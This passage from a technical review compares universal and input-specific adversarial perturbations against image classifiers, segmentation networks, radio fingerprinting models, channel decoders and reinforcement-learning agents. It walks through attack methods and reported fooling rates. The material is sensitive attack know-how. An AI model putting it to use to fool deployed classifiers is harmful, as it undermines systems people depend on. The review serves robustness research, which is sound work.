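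A curved subspace also explains why repeated runs of the earlier algorithm gave nearly perpendicular perturbations. Any direction in the subspace can serve as a universal perturbation, and two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a normalised inner product of only about 0.1. The curved subspaces of LeNet and another CIFAR-10 network overlapped, which helps to explain why universal perturbations transfer between models.

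*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that how easily a classifier can be fooled in general depends on the distance to the decision boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes that distance at 1. The smallest input-specific perturbation therefore has a norm of 1 whether the boundary is flat or curved, and curvature only brings the universal perturbation closer to that size.

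### Shared directions in the hidden layers

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets look for shared directions inside the network by finding the perturbation that most disturbs the output of one hidden layer. They assume that the disturbance will grow through the later layers and change the label. Their method uses neither labels nor decision boundaries to find the perturbation.

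For a small δ, the layer's output changes by roughly J(x)δ. Here J(x) is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each of its outputs with respect to each input value. With a batch of images xⱼ, they solve

maximise Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)δ‖_q^q subject to ‖δ‖_p = ε.

The solution is a (p, q)-singular vector of the matrix formed by stacking the images' Jacobians. With p = q = 2, it is the ordinary first singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose p = ∞ to match the usual limit on perturbation size and q = 10 for most of their tests.

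They find it with a version of the power method, which repeats the following steps.

1. Multiply the current δ by the stacked Jacobian.
2. Raise the size of each resulting entry to the power q − 1 and keep its sign.
3. Multiply by the transpose of the stacked Jacobian.
4. Replace each entry by +ε or −ε according to its sign.

Storing the matrix would take about 30 terabytes for 64 images and an early layer of the VGG-19 network. The method avoids this by computing the two products directly with automatic differentiation.

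With 64 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the best perturbations fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. Changing q to 5 raised the VGG-19 rate to about 63%. The paper's headline figure of more than 60% from 64 images therefore applies to VGG-19, the most vulnerable of the three networks. With 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the per-image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with 128 images, it reached only about 20%. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later extended the method to perturbations that change only a limited number of input values.

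Layers near the input tended to give the strongest perturbations. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to every image, so the Jacobian is identical for all images up to the first nonlinear step. Deeper in the network, the Jacobian depends increasingly on which units each image activates. The similarity across images in early layers probably helps explain why so few images are enough.

However, a large disturbance in a hidden layer does not always change the label. Of the four VGG-19 layers reported, the one with the largest singular value gave a fooling rate of 52%, lower than the 60% from the one with the smallest. The perturbation computed on VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, while the perturbation computed on VGG-16 itself fooled it on 52%. The method therefore missed the best universal perturbation for VGG-16, and its fooling rates are lower than a shared direction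 can achieve.

### The directions a network classifies by

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argue that the shared directions in which a network is vulnerable are the same ones it uses to classify.

They repeated the curvature analysis for one class at a time, using the boundary between that class and its closest neighbours. Moving images either way along a positively curved direction pushed them into the class, while moving along a negatively curved direction pushed images of the class out of it. Flat directions had almost no effect. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer changed the prediction to "frog".

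Adding more of the pattern moved the "frog" score along nearly the same curve for every image, only shifted up or down. The score is therefore roughly the sum of two terms, one that depends on how much of the pattern is present and one that depends on the rest of the image. Adding a fixed amount of the pattern then changes the score about equally on any image, much as a fixed perturbation does in a linear classifier.

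To test whether classification depends on these directions, Jetley and colleagues projected each image onto a subspace spanned by a few directions per class and measured the network's accuracy on the projected images. In many cases, keeping only a small number of the most curved directions preserved nearly all of the network's usual accuracy, while keeping the same number of flat directions preserved little. Fitted and universal perturbations both had large components in the subspaces that were useful for classification. The singular vectors of a collection of fitted perturbations gave the same pattern, so the researchers could extend the analysis to ImageNet networks, where computing curvature is impractical.

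Some overlap between the directions a network uses to classify and those an attacker can exploit is unavoidable, because a direction that does not affect the output is useful for neither. The more informative results are that a few directions account for most of the accuracy and that the network's response along them hardly depends on the image.

Jetley and colleagues conclude that a defence cannot remove the vulnerable directions without losing accuracy. They tested this on AlexNet by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. Input-specific perturbations computed for the original network fooled it on every image without resizing and on 41.65% of images with resizing. Making the perturbations ten times larger raised the rate with resizing to 88.30%, though their norm was still only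 about 1.5% of the image's. The conclusion applies to networks with ordinary training, and a different training method could change which directions a network relies on.

### How training creates a shared direction

Later theory derives shared directions from the training process, though only for very simple networks. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study two-layer networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. They train the networks by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The n training examples xᵢ, with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, each have length √d and are nearly orthogonal to one another.

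If training fits the data, it converges towards a network that can be fooled with a single vector z = η·Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where η is a small positive number. The network's prediction flips on every training example when z is subtracted from those of class +1 and added to those of class −1. When neither class is rare, the norm of z is of the order of √(d/n), which stays bounded as d grows if the examples are nearly orthogonal and n is proportional to d. But by the same theory, there is also a network that fits the same data and withstands any perturbation with norm up to a fixed fraction of √d.

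The vulnerability comes from the weights that training produces. Each unit's weight vector becomes a weighted sum of training examples. Because of the signs in these sums, adding z raises the input of every unit that pushes the output towards +1 and lowers the input of every unit that pushes it towards −1. Each unit's input changes only slightly, but all the changes push the output towards +1.

Since z needs opposite signs for the two classes, it is a class-wise perturbation rather than a universal one. The theorem also holds only for training sets of limited size, but Vardi and colleagues found experimentally that the same perturbation still flips almost all the labels when there are many more examples than dimensions.

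Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result to new inputs and large training sets when the data form clusters with nearly orthogonal centres. Their perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so it works on any network that this kind of training produces. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, show that the weakness is avoidable, because gradient flow on clustered data leads to a robust network if a polynomial version of the ReLU replaces the usual one.

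### What fitting still adds

These theorems all give upper limits on the size of a universal perturbation. None proves that it must be much larger than a fitted one, so they leave most of the factor of forty on CaffeNet unexplained. The geometry suggests a reason. A fitted perturbation goes straight to the boundary along the image's normal, while a universal one reaches most boundaries at an angle. In the circle example, the direct route has length 1 and the sideways route about 10.

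Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure this loss in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*. They attack neural networks trained as channel decoders, which recover messages from noisy signals. For an input with gradient q, moving a distance α along a unit direction u raises a smoothed version of the loss by at least α(u · q) − (β/2)α², where β now limits how fast the gradient can change. The best α is (u · q)/β, which guarantees a rise of (u · q)²/(2β). The shared direction with the highest average guarantee is therefore the top eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ over inputs. For gradients of equal length, this is the first singular vector of the matrix whose columns are the gradients.

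If each input could have its own direction, u would point along q and the guarantee would be ‖q‖²/(2β). The average guarantee for a shared direction, divided by the average for input-specific directions, equals the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. This ratio is 1 if all gradients lie on one line, and 1/m if they spread evenly over m perpendicular directions. The faster the singular values fall, the less an attacker loses by using one direction for every input. Like the singular values, the ratio ignores the gradients' signs, because α may be positive for one input and negative for another.

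Lei and colleagues also bound how many samples an attacker needs to estimate the shared direction. The number grows only with the logarithm of the input's dimension, but it rises steeply when the two largest eigenvalues are close together. The bound is consistent with the finding that universal attacks on images can succeed using a few dozen samples, although the theorem applies to a smoothed loss with bounded gradients.

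In their experiments, they limited every perturbation to a thousandth of the signal's norm. For one decoder and code at the highest signal quality they tested, decoding failed for 1 in 50,000 messages without an attack and 1 in 9,800 with random noise. It failed for 1 in 340 with the top eigenvector as a universal perturbation, 1 in 170 with a perturbation fitted by a single gradient step, and 1 in 26 with PGD.

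Across the four codes tested on this decoder at that signal quality, the single-step fitted attack caused 1.6 to 3.2 times as many failures as the eigenvector, and PGD caused 2.3 to 6.5 times as many as the single step. On three of the four codes, the attacker gained more from recomputing the gradient after each step than from fitting the first step to the input. The proportions may differ for image classifiers, but an analysis of gradients or normals at a single point per input cannot explain the gain from recomputing the gradient.

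## Measured strength: the two kinds compared on the same models

Most published fooling rates for universal perturbations come from ImageNet classifiers attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Zhang and colleagues collected these rates for attackers with full access to the model. The table gives the rates for four methods that also use ImageNet training images.

| Universal method | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet152 |
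|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image corrections (2017) | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| Generator network (2018) | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| Gradient on a margin loss (2020) | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Gradient on a similarity loss (2021) | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |

The rise from 78.3% to 97.4% on VGG-16 is due to better search methods, since the networks and the budget stayed the same. Comparing the 2017 figure with a strong input-specific attack would therefore have overstated the strength lost by using one perturbation for every input by 19 percentage points.

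The fooling rate also depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of the ImageNet validation images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and on 93.9% with an ℓ2 budget of 2,000. The ℓ2 budget gave the higher rate even though a pattern that uses the full ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 norm of nearly 4,000. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change on the pixels where it has the most effect.

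### Fitted perturbations at the same budget

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, ran a shared and a fitted attack on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. They trained both attacks on 20,000 images in five passes and tested them on the ImageNet validation set. The shared attack optimises a single pattern by gradient steps. The fitted attack trains a generator, a second neural network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it. Weng and colleagues call both attacks universal because one trained generator works on any image, but the generator's perturbations are input-specific because they differ from image to image.

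A generator is a weak way to fit perturbations, though, because it computes each one in a single pass without testing it against the target model, whereas PGD does so at every step. Its fooling rates are therefore lower limits on what fitted attacks can reach.

The table gives average fooling rates over the three networks for six losses, with ImageNet images for training.

| Loss the attacker optimises | One shared pattern | Generator, fitted to each image | Difference (points) |
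|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the hidden layers' outputs | 90.0% | 92.2% | 2.2 |
| Similarity of class scores before and after | 96.1% | 95.6% | −0.5 |
| Margin between the original class and the runner-up | 88.3% | 97.9% | 9.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 94.2% | 99.0% | 4.7 |
| Cross-entropy towards the least likely class | 87.9% | 87.8% | −0.2 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 94.2% | 98.5% | 4.3 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that universal and input-specific perturbations do not differ significantly in fooling rate. The choice of loss changes the universal perturbation's fooling rate by about 8 points, more than the difference between the two kinds under five of the six losses.

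However, a fooling rate cannot exceed 100%, and both kinds come close to that at this budget. With cross-entropy on VGG-16, the shared pattern leaves the label unchanged on 3.8% of images, and the generator does so on 0.4%. The difference is only 3.4 points, but about nine times as many images keep their label under the shared pattern. On ResNet-50 the figures are 8.2% and 2.0%, which differ by a factor of about four.

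Because a fooling rate cannot exceed 100%, a small gap between the two kinds' rates can hide a much larger difference in the budget each needs. In an invented example, fitted perturbations change the label at a budget between 0.5 and 2, depending on the image, and the best universal perturbation needs between 3 and 9. Both kinds then fool the model on every image at a budget of 10, but at a budget of 2 the fitted perturbations still fool it on every image and the universal one on none. The example fits the earlier observation by Shafahi and colleagues that a budget of 2 is often enough for fitted perturbations. Fooling rates at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 would show far more clearly than another figure at 10 how much extra budget a perturbation needs to work across images.

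In tests by Poursaeed and colleagues on the ImageNet validation set, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the universal perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of images, while perturbations that a generator fitted to each image fooled it on 80.8%. On VGG-19 the fitted perturbations did better, as expected, with 84.1% against 80.1%. The universal perturbation's higher rate on VGG-16 means that the generator fell well short of the best fitted perturbations. The later generator by Weng and colleagues reached 99.6% on VGG-16 at the same budget.

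### Three budgets on street scenes

Poursaeed and colleagues also compared the two kinds on semantic segmentation, where the model assigns a class to every pixel. They attacked FCN-8s, a segmentation network, on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. They used generators for both kinds, so the searches are similar. The generator for the universal perturbation took a fixed random pattern as input, so its output was always the same, while the generator for the input-specific perturbations took the photograph. They scaled every output to the same ℓ∞ limit, so the budgets match.

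For untargeted attacks, they measured the mean intersection over union (IoU). The IoU for one class is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to that class, divided by the number that either belong to it or receive its label. If a model labels 100 pixels as road, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 20 road pixels, its IoU for road is 80/120, or 67%. They averaged the IoU over all classes, and a lower mean indicates a stronger attack. In targeted attacks, the attacker wants the model to output one fixed label map for every photograph, and the success rate is the share of output pixels that match that map.

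| ℓ∞ budget | Mean IoU, universal | Mean IoU, fitted | Targeted success, universal | Targeted success, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.8% | 6.9% | 79.5% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 2.1% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.4% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Fitted perturbations are stronger in every row. As the budget grows, the gap in mean IoU shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.7 when measured as a difference, but grows from 1.9 to 5.3 when measured as a ratio.

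Comparing budgets avoids this problem. The universal perturbation with a budget of 20 reaches the same mean IoU as perturbations fitted to each image with a budget of 10. With a budget of 10, it does more damage than the fitted ones with a budget of 5. The targeted results follow the same pattern. In this experiment, doubling the budget is therefore enough to make up for using the same perturbation on every image.

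A factor of two is small next to the factor of forty that separates the universal perturbation for CaffeNet from the smallest fitted perturbation for a typical image. One reason is that the generator is a weak method of fitting a perturbation to an image. Another may be that the task requires a perturbation fitted to one photograph to change about half a million predictions at once, one for each pixel after the researchers reduced the photographs to 1,024 by 512. Such a perturbation has to compromise between pixels, much as a universal perturbation has to compromise between images.

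### Ten transmitters and the 90% ceiling

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds on classifiers that identify which of ten LoRa devices (low-power radio transmitters) sent a packet. The classifiers rely on slight manufacturing differences that distort each device's signal. The budget is the ratio of the perturbation's power to the signal's, in decibels. At −40 dB, the perturbation has a ten-thousandth of the signal's power, or 1% of its amplitude.

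At that budget and with full access to the model, both the one-step gradient attack and PGD made two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, misclassify close to 100% of packets. The universal perturbation made the LSTM misclassify about 80% and the GRU about 60%. The gap is much wider than on ImageNet because the budget is too small for the universal attack to reach its maximum success rate.

Both kinds of perturbation have the same power budget, which is equivalent to the same ℓ2 norm relative to the signal. The input-specific attacks step by the sign of the gradient, which is optimal for an ℓ∞ budget but not for an ℓ2 one, so a better input-specific attack could widen the gap. But Ma and colleagues computed the universal perturbation with the 2017 method of per-image corrections, and a direct search on the average loss could narrow the gap.

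The gap was also large on a convolutional network. The universal perturbation needed −16 dB to make the network misclassify 83.8% of packets. PGD at −30 dB, with a fifth of that amplitude, reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. Ma and colleagues also give a success rate of 96.2% for PGD at −54 dB, which would make the difference in amplitude far larger. That figure is hard to reconcile with the slightly lower success at −30 dB, where the perturbation had about 250 times the power.

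As the budget grew, the universal attack levelled off at a success rate of 90%. Ma and colleagues explain that a strong universal perturbation makes the classifier attribute every packet to the same device. Packets that really come from that device are still classified correctly, so with ten classes the attack cannot exceed 90%. Perturbations fitted to each packet do not have this limit.

The number of classes therefore determines how far the gap shrinks at large budgets. It falls to 0.1 points with 1,000 classes, but only to 10 points with ten classes and 50 with two, unless the ceiling doesn't apply to the network, as with some of the chest X-ray classifiers.

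Failure rates for the channel decoders that Lei and colleagues attacked are even further from any ceiling. In the results given earlier, PGD caused 13 times as many decoding failures as the universal perturbation with the same budget, but the difference was only about 3.6 percentage points, about the same as on VGG-16 with cross-entropy.

### Choosing the wrong answer

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones for both kinds of perturbation. On the convolutional network for radio signals, untargeted PGD caused errors on nearly 95% of packets at −30 dB. PGD aimed at one device made the network attribute only 21.3% of packets to that device at −30 dB, and about a tenth of the packets came from it anyway. The share attributed to it rose to 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB.

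This may explain why the universal perturbation needed so much power on that network. At high power, it makes the network attribute all packets to one device, so it acts like a targeted attack whose target is whichever device is easiest to imitate. The −16 dB it needed is within the range where targeted PGD works well. Much of the extra power may therefore be needed to push every packet towards the same class, and less of it to do so with a single pattern. Ma and colleagues did not run a targeted universal attack, which would have tested this.

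On ImageNet, the evidence on targeted attacks conflicts. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. In untargeted attacks, the universal perturbation had a fooling rate of 82.7% and perturbations fitted to each image had a rate of 98.3%, a gap of about 16 points. In targeted attacks, the success rates averaged over ten randomly chosen target classes were 52.0% and 89.1%, a gap of about 37 points. The gap was about 31 points when the target was "knot" (63.6% and 95.0%) and about 28 points when it was "teapot" (62.2% and 90.6%).

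Weng and colleagues found the opposite at the same budget, using eight target classes and their three networks. With cross-entropy, the shared pattern had an average targeted success rate of 76.6%, compared with 69.0% for the generator. Most of this difference comes from ResNet-50, where the shared pattern reached 73.2% and the generator 54.7%. On VGG-16, the generator was slightly ahead, with 79.7% against 78.8%.

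Differences in how well the studies searched for perturbations probably explain much of the conflict. Poursaeed and colleagues used a generator even for the universal perturbation, while Weng and colleagues optimised the pattern directly and exceeded 70% on every network. The 52.0% on Inception-v3 may therefore understate what a universal perturbation can achieve. The generator's low rate on ResNet-50 must likewise understate what fitting a perturbation to each image can achieve. Neither study ran PGD on each image, so the size of the gap for targeted attacks on ImageNet remains uncertain.

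### When a static pattern wins

Universal perturbations were also stronger in a test on agents that act over time. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns to act from images and rewards and keeps an internal state summarising earlier frames. Each frame is a separate input, so a universal perturbation is one fixed pattern applied throughout the episode, while an input-specific attack computes a new perturbation for every frame.

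The researchers trained one agent to make a simulated figure walk, one to play Pong and one to survive in a game called Crafter. Every attack had full access to the agent and an ℓ∞ budget of 24 on images of 64 by 64 pixels. The table shows how much each attack reduced the agent's total reward.

| Attack | Perturbation | Walking | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAP-RL | One static pattern | 23.3% | 14.3% | 29.7% |
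| MAD | Fitted to each frame | 1.8% | 66.7% | 19.8% |
| PA-AD | Fitted to each frame | 17.4% | 19.0% | 19.8% |
| Illusory | Fitted to each frame | 16.5% | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| DAPGD | Fitted to each frame | 18.8% | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| CIVA | 32 fixed patterns, mixed anew for each frame | 26.1% | 85.7% | 29.7% |

On walking and Crafter, the static pattern did more damage than each of the four ordinary fitted attacks, but on Pong it did more damage than only one of them. Wherever the static pattern did more damage, the fitted attack must have failed to find the best perturbations. One reason is that most of these attacks do not directly maximise the loss of reward. MAD, for example, maximises the change in the agent's action probabilities on the current frame, which may not reduce the reward over the episode by much.

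Wang and colleagues argue that the agent's internal state dilutes perturbations that vary from frame to frame. Their attack, CIVA, limits this variation. It runs PGD on 600 frames to lower the agent's estimate of its future reward, then extracts the 32 leading singular vectors of the resulting perturbations. During the attack, it recomputes only the weights of these 32 patterns for each frame and smooths the weights over time. CIVA is therefore partly universal and partly input-specific, and it did at least as well as the static pattern on all three tasks.

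When both the restriction to 32 patterns and the smoothing were removed, the reduction in reward on the walking task fell from 26.1% to 12.6%. Removing only the smoothing raised the reduction slightly, to 26.8%, although the perturbation then changed nearly three times as much between frames. The advantage therefore came from the shared patterns, which only partly supports the dilution argument.

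Attacks with equal limits may use different amounts of their budgets. On the walking task, frames perturbed by unrestricted PGD had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.91, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.71 for CIVA. The unrestricted attack may simply have changed the images less.

The rewards are also less precise than they appear in the table. Wang and colleagues describe each reward as a mean over five episodes, but all seven means for Pong, including the one without an attack, are whole numbers, and all seven for Crafter end in .10. This would be unlikely if rewards varied between episodes, so one-point differences in those two games are poor evidence about which attack is stronger.

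### The data behind a universal perturbation

A universal attacker needs something to stand in for the future inputs, and the gap can widen if this is a poor substitute.

Attacks trained on ordinary photographs from another source usually still work well. Weng and colleagues repeated their ImageNet attacks with training images from COCO, keeping the same networks and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The shared pattern's average fooling rate fell only from 94.2% to 93.3% with cross-entropy and from 96.1% to 95.6% with the similarity loss. They conclude that the training data hardly matter, but the margin loss is an exception. With that loss, the shared pattern's average fell from 88.3% to 77.5%, and its rate on ResNet-50 from 87.3% to 72.9%. The generator's average with the same loss fell by only about one point.

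They also found that 100 images were enough for high fooling rates on ResNet-50, and that using more helped little. The attack by Shafahi and colleagues improved significantly with more than one image per class, but it was tested on a different network and used a different loss, so it is unclear how many images an attacker needs in general.

Universal attackers do worse without any photographs. Zhang and colleagues list results for such methods on ImageNet, again mostly with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The earliest method looks for a pattern that produces large outputs in every layer when fed to the network alone. It fooled VGG-16 on 47.1% of images. A later method uses artificial images assembled like jigsaws, with smooth patches and a mixture of fine and coarse detail. It reached 89.5% on VGG-16 and 65.4% on ResNet152, compared with 97.4% and 90.2% when the same research group used ImageNet images.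 The loss from working without data therefore depends strongly on the network. A fitted attacker who runs PGD has no such loss, because PGD needs only the image under attack.

### Four citations for "less aggressive"

Wu and colleagues cite four papers for the claim that universal perturbations are less aggressive than input-specific ones. One is the survey by Zhang and colleagues, and the other three are about class-discriminative, double targeted and data-free universal perturbations.

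The survey does not compare the strength of the two kinds. It introduces input-specific attacks because most universal methods build on them, but it gives no fooling rates for them. Both of its results tables list only universal methods. One of these reaches a fooling rate of 97.4% on VGG-16, so universal perturbations can be strong.

A class-discriminative perturbation is a single pattern meant to fool the model on a few chosen classes without affecting the others. Zhang and colleagues say the aim is stealth, because users soon notice a system that fails on everything. A double targeted perturbation makes the model classify images of one chosen class as another chosen class. Weng and colleagues give a loss for each kind, with one part that pushes images of the chosen classes towards the wrong answer and another that keeps predictions correct on the remaining classes. Both parts use the same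 pattern. Neither survey mentions a comparison with input-specific perturbations.

Even a low overall fooling rate in such a study would be weak evidence about universal perturbations in general, because a class-discriminative attack aims to fool the model only on chosen classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the attack fools the model on every image of the two it targets and on no others. It has fully succeeded with an overall fooling rate of 20%. An ordinary universal perturbation with the same budget might reach 90% on the same model.

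Work on data-free perturbations studies how much a universal attacker loses by not having the training images. It naturally compares universal perturbations computed with and without those images, as in the survey's results table. The drop from 90.2% to 65.4% on ResNet152 shows how much the images help a universal attacker, but it doesn't compare universal attacks with input-specific ones.

The claim is still correct for the best perturbations of each kind, though the experiments on radio signals, channel decoders and street scenes support it better than these citations do. But a defence that steers attackers towards universal perturbations needs the difference to be large for its own model and budget. The survey gives no figure for that difference, and its fooling rates above 90% on undefended ImageNet networks suggest that universal perturbations would still be very strong at an ℓ∞ budget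 of 10.

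## What each kind of perturbation contains

Park and colleagues studied what in a universal perturbation fools a network, which measurements of strength don't explain. They compared PGD perturbations that differ only in whether images share them. They attacked a ResNet-18 with 95.7% accuracy on ImageNet-M10, which groups 60 ImageNet classes into ten broader ones such as "bird", "truck" and "fungus". Most of their experiments used an ℓ2 budget of 6.0, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, this changes each value by about 4 brightness levels out of 255.

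They used only targeted perturbations, because one aimed at "bird" should contain whatever the network associates with birds.

### Patterns that people can recognise

When magnified, the input-specific perturbations look like noise, while the universal ones contain recognisable pieces of their target class, such as the heads of birds and cats or the outlines of cars. To test whether these pieces are what fools the network, Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from a universal perturbation and measured the targeted success rate of each patch alone. They scaled the ℓ2 patches to equal norms so that none would do better just because of its magnitude. The most successful patches looked most like the target class, though the researchers judged the resemblance by eye.

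With an ℓ∞ budget, even the patches with low success rates contributed to the success of the whole perturbation. Its success rate fell when the researchers blanked these patches out or replaced them with copies of the best patch.

In a second test, the researchers shifted the perturbations horizontally or vertically, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the opposite edge. They fitted a perturbation to each of 256 test images, shifted it and added it back to the same image. After a shift of more than eight pixels, these input-specific perturbations had a targeted success rate of 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Universal perturbations stayed above chance after shifts of various sizes.

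An attacker computes a universal perturbation to work on any plausible image, which includes both a photograph and a shifted copy of it. Suppose the attacker adds the perturbation to the shifted copy, then moves the combined image back to the original position. If the network mostly ignores shifts, this move should not change the prediction. The result is the original photograph with a shifted perturbation, so the shifted perturbation should work too. An input-specific perturbation only has to work in one position on one image.

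The shift test also casts doubt on Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' view that their five universal perturbations were diverse because the inner products between them were small. A detailed pattern can be nearly perpendicular to a shifted copy of itself, so a small inner product does not mean that two perturbations have different content. Park and colleagues found that repeated runs for one target gave similar-looking patterns, and that a penalty meant to increase variety mostly rearranged them. They got clearly different patterns by training a network on the 60 original classes and targeting one kind of bird at a time. One perturbation contained the outline of a chicken, and another contained the neck of an ostrich.

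Whether a universal perturbation contains recognisable content also depends on the network. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) reports none in universal perturbations for networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then adapted to another task.

### A test for features that generalise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, devised a way to tell whether a perturbation exploits an accident of one network's weights or contains patterns that help distinguish classes.

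They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation in the allowed set S:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the class. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5 for a faint texture and 0.8 for the shape of a tail. If the budget lets an attacker lower this product by 2 for the texture and by 0.1 for the tail on every image, the averages become −1.5 and 0.7, so the texture is a non-robust feature and the tail is a robust one.

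The test works as follows.

1. Take a training image and pick a target class at random.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an existing network assign the image to that class.
3. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label. A picture of a dog may now have the label "bird".
4. Train a new network on these images alone.
5. Measure its accuracy on clean test images with their correct labels.

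The labels in the new training set are random targets, unrelated to what the images visibly show, so nearly all of them look wrong to a person. A new network trained on this set can therefore only do well on clean images if the perturbations contain patterns that also predict the class of ordinary images. With input-specific perturbations, Ilyas and colleagues reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a subset of ImageNet. Training on the original images gave 95.3% and 96.6%.

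Robust feature leakage cannot account for this result. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly towards the target class, and a new network might learn from many such shifts. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also ran a harder version in which the original class determines the target, so that every dog, for example, is labelled "bird". A network that learns from the robust features in these images will classify clean images of dogs as birds. Accuracy on clean images was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset.

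### Shared perturbations in the same test

Park and colleagues ran the random-target version with both kinds of perturbation. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on clean images. Chance accuracy is 10% in every row.

| Images | Budget | Trained on fitted perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10 | ℓ2, 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
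| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Universal perturbations do not succeed on every image, which could have made the comparison unfair. Park and colleagues therefore kept only the images on which the perturbations succeeded and reduced the other training set to match. To save computing time, they also used one universal perturbation for a whole batch of images. Using more distinct perturbations raised the accuracy only slightly.

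An accuracy of 23% is low enough that leakage might explain all of it. For comparison, a ResNet-18 with random, untrained hidden layers exceeds 30%. Park and colleagues tested for leakage in the ℓ∞ perturbations by tying each target to the original class. Accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, still well above chance.

They also trained only a final linear layer on features from networks they had already trained. Features from an ordinary network gave 36.9%, compared with 22.3% from an adversarially trained one. If the universal perturbations worked only through robust features, the adversarially trained network's features should have done at least as well. But the ordinary network had learned its features from clean images, so the 36.9% doesn't fairly measure what the perturbations contain.

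Multiplying a universal perturbation for "bird" by increasing factors raised its success rate on ordinary networks, but had no effect on an adversarially trained network at any scale. The faint bird's head that people can see in the pattern is therefore probably a non-robust feature. This qualifies the view of Ilyas and colleagues that such features are incomprehensible to humans.

### From one image to 256

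Park and colleagues repeated the test with each perturbation fitted to a group of K images, to find the value of K at which the signal disappears. When K = 1, the perturbation is input-specific.

| Images sharing a perturbation (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy falls by 17 points as soon as two images share a perturbation, stays at about the same level until eight do, and drops again at 16. The rise at K = 4 is small and could be due to chance in training. The values are also not perfectly comparable, because the researchers reported the best result from several training settings for fully universal perturbations but used a single setting for the intermediate group sizes. This may be why accuracy was lower when 256 images shared a perturbation than the 23.2%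 for fully universal perturbations.

The perturbations became clearly recognisable only when about 64 or more images shared them. Most of the signal had already disappeared with fewer images, so the loss can't have happened because the pattern came to look like a bird.

The drop at K = 2 does not seem to occur only because the two images split the budget and each effectively gets a weaker perturbation. Park and colleagues tested this by halving the budget for input-specific perturbations from 6.0 to 3.0. Accuracy was 76.6%, slightly higher than with the full budget and far above the 57.1% for pairs, so a weaker perturbation does not contain less signal, at least in this range. Park and colleagues suggest that a perturbation for two images has to interact with different non-robust features in each, which changes its content as well as its effective size.

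Making the images more alike helped very little. Perturbations computed on randomly chosen images gave 23.2%, those from a single class gave 23.9%, and those from a single original ImageNet class, such as one breed of terrier, gave 27.1%. So even a class-wise perturbation, which nearly as many images share as a universal one, lacks most of the signal that input-specific perturbations contain.

### Which part of the input determines the output

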